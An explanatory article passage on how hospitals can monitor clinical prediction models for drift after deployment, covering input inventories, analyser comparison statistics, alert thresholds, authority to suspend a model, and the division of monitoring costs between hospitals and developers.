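Accredited laboratories often have many of these skills already, but this fairly simple tool still took a mid-sized team more than three years. The team spent much of that time connecting the tool to the hospital's image system for the first time. In the guide, the team describes its own work and doesn't compare the routine with a simpler one.

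### A routine for other models

A hospital can apply the same approach to models that use health records. It starts with an inventory of each model's inputs, where they come from, and who would know about a change. For a hypothetical American hospital, part of it might look like this:

| Input | Source | Who gives notice | Changes to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Laboratory analyser | Laboratory manager | New analyser, reagent, calibrator or unit |
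| Earlier diagnoses | ICD-10-CM codes | Head of coding | Annual update, new payment rule, AI scribe |
| Medications | Live data feed | IT department | Software update, change from orders to administered drugs |
| Chest X-ray | Scanner and its software | Radiology manager | New scanner, software update, new protocol |

Many commercial models are proprietary, so the hospital needs the developer's help to complete the list. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose what went into a device in something like a nutrition label. A hospital could require a list of inputs before buying a model.

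A laboratory should tell the people monitoring a model before it changes equipment, while the old equipment is still there for comparison. Suppose the laboratory runs leftover blood from 40 patients through both its old and new analysers. The new one reads 0.4 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2 ÷ √40, or about 0.03, so the shift is clearly not due to chance.

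The hospital can then run the model twice for each patient, once with each result. If the model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of lactate, a reading that is 0.4 higher raises a predicted risk of 14% to 16.6%, which would trigger an alert at a threshold of 15%. The hospital can prevent this by subtracting 0.4 from the new readings before they reach the model, then run the model again to confirm that the correction works.

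Pathology slides are easy to scan twice, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. A radiology department can instead use both the old and new machines for a few weeks, assign similar patients to each, and compare the model's scores.

Changes that nobody announces require regular monitoring with alarm thresholds. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a set of these:

| Measure | Proposed threshold |
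|---|---|
| Population stability index | Above 0.1: investigate; above 0.2: retrain |
| AUROC | Fall of more than 5%: review |
| Calibration slope | Deviation of more than 20%: review |
| Brier score | Rise of more than 15%: review |

In one untested proposal, an alert can be yellow (investigate), orange (recalibrate) or red (return to the previous version), and a person reviews the cause before anyone acts. The proposal recommends that hospitals adjust the numbers to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

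Some of the thresholds would prompt unnecessary retraining or alarms. The stability index alone is a poor reason to retrain, because an input can shift without harming predictions, and a new analyser may need only a conversion. The Brier score can rise because a disease has become more common. If a model correctly gives every patient the average risk, an increase in that risk from 5% to 6% raises the score by 19%, enough for an alarm. The list also lacks a comparison of the average predicted risk with the observed frequency, which would have detected EuroSCORE's overprediction.

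Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the model off. Schabacker asks hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. The person who can suspend it has to be reachable at night, and ward staff need to know how to screen patients while the model is off. A hospital can test these arrangements with a drill.

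### Who should pay

Hospitals and developers each have good reasons to want the other to monitor deployed models. The hospital chooses the analyser, the coding practices and the patients, and it holds the outcome data. A developer with 500 customers can't follow every change of reagent. But the developer sells the model and knows how it works, and 500 hospitals that each tested the same new scanner would duplicate work.

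Their organisations take positions that broadly follow these interests. AHA (2025) responded to the FDA's request for comment on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations. According to 24x7, it asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules, and address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals. ATA Action, which represents telehealth organisations, called for manufacturer accountability and change control plans, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from the device makers' association AdvaMed, stresses that the FDA's oversight already continues after a product is on the market.

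Hospitals and developers could sensibly divide the work according to what each knows. Hospitals would report changes in equipment and coding and supply data on patient outcomes, while developers would test how those changes affect the model and provide corrections. The AI Act divides duties in a similar way, but it doesn't set the price, and a developer can pass its costs on in the licence fee.

Even with enough money, small hospitals may have too few patients to detect a decline in a model's performance. The table shows how much a year's results vary by chance for a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80, if 5% of patients have the outcome and nothing has changed.

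| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected outcomes | 50 | 1,000 |
| Range of observed outcomes (95%) | 36 to 64 | 940 to 1,060 |
| Range of observed AUROC (95%) | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

A fall of 5%, from 0.80 to 0.76, would be clear at the large hospital but could easily be due to chance at the small one. Twenty small hospitals could pool their results to reach the same precision. Pooling would reveal a decline that affected all of them, such as one caused by a new treatment, but could hide a fault at the one hospital with a new analyser. That hospital would do better to test its analyser in advance, since even a small laboratory can obtain the 40 blood samples needed.
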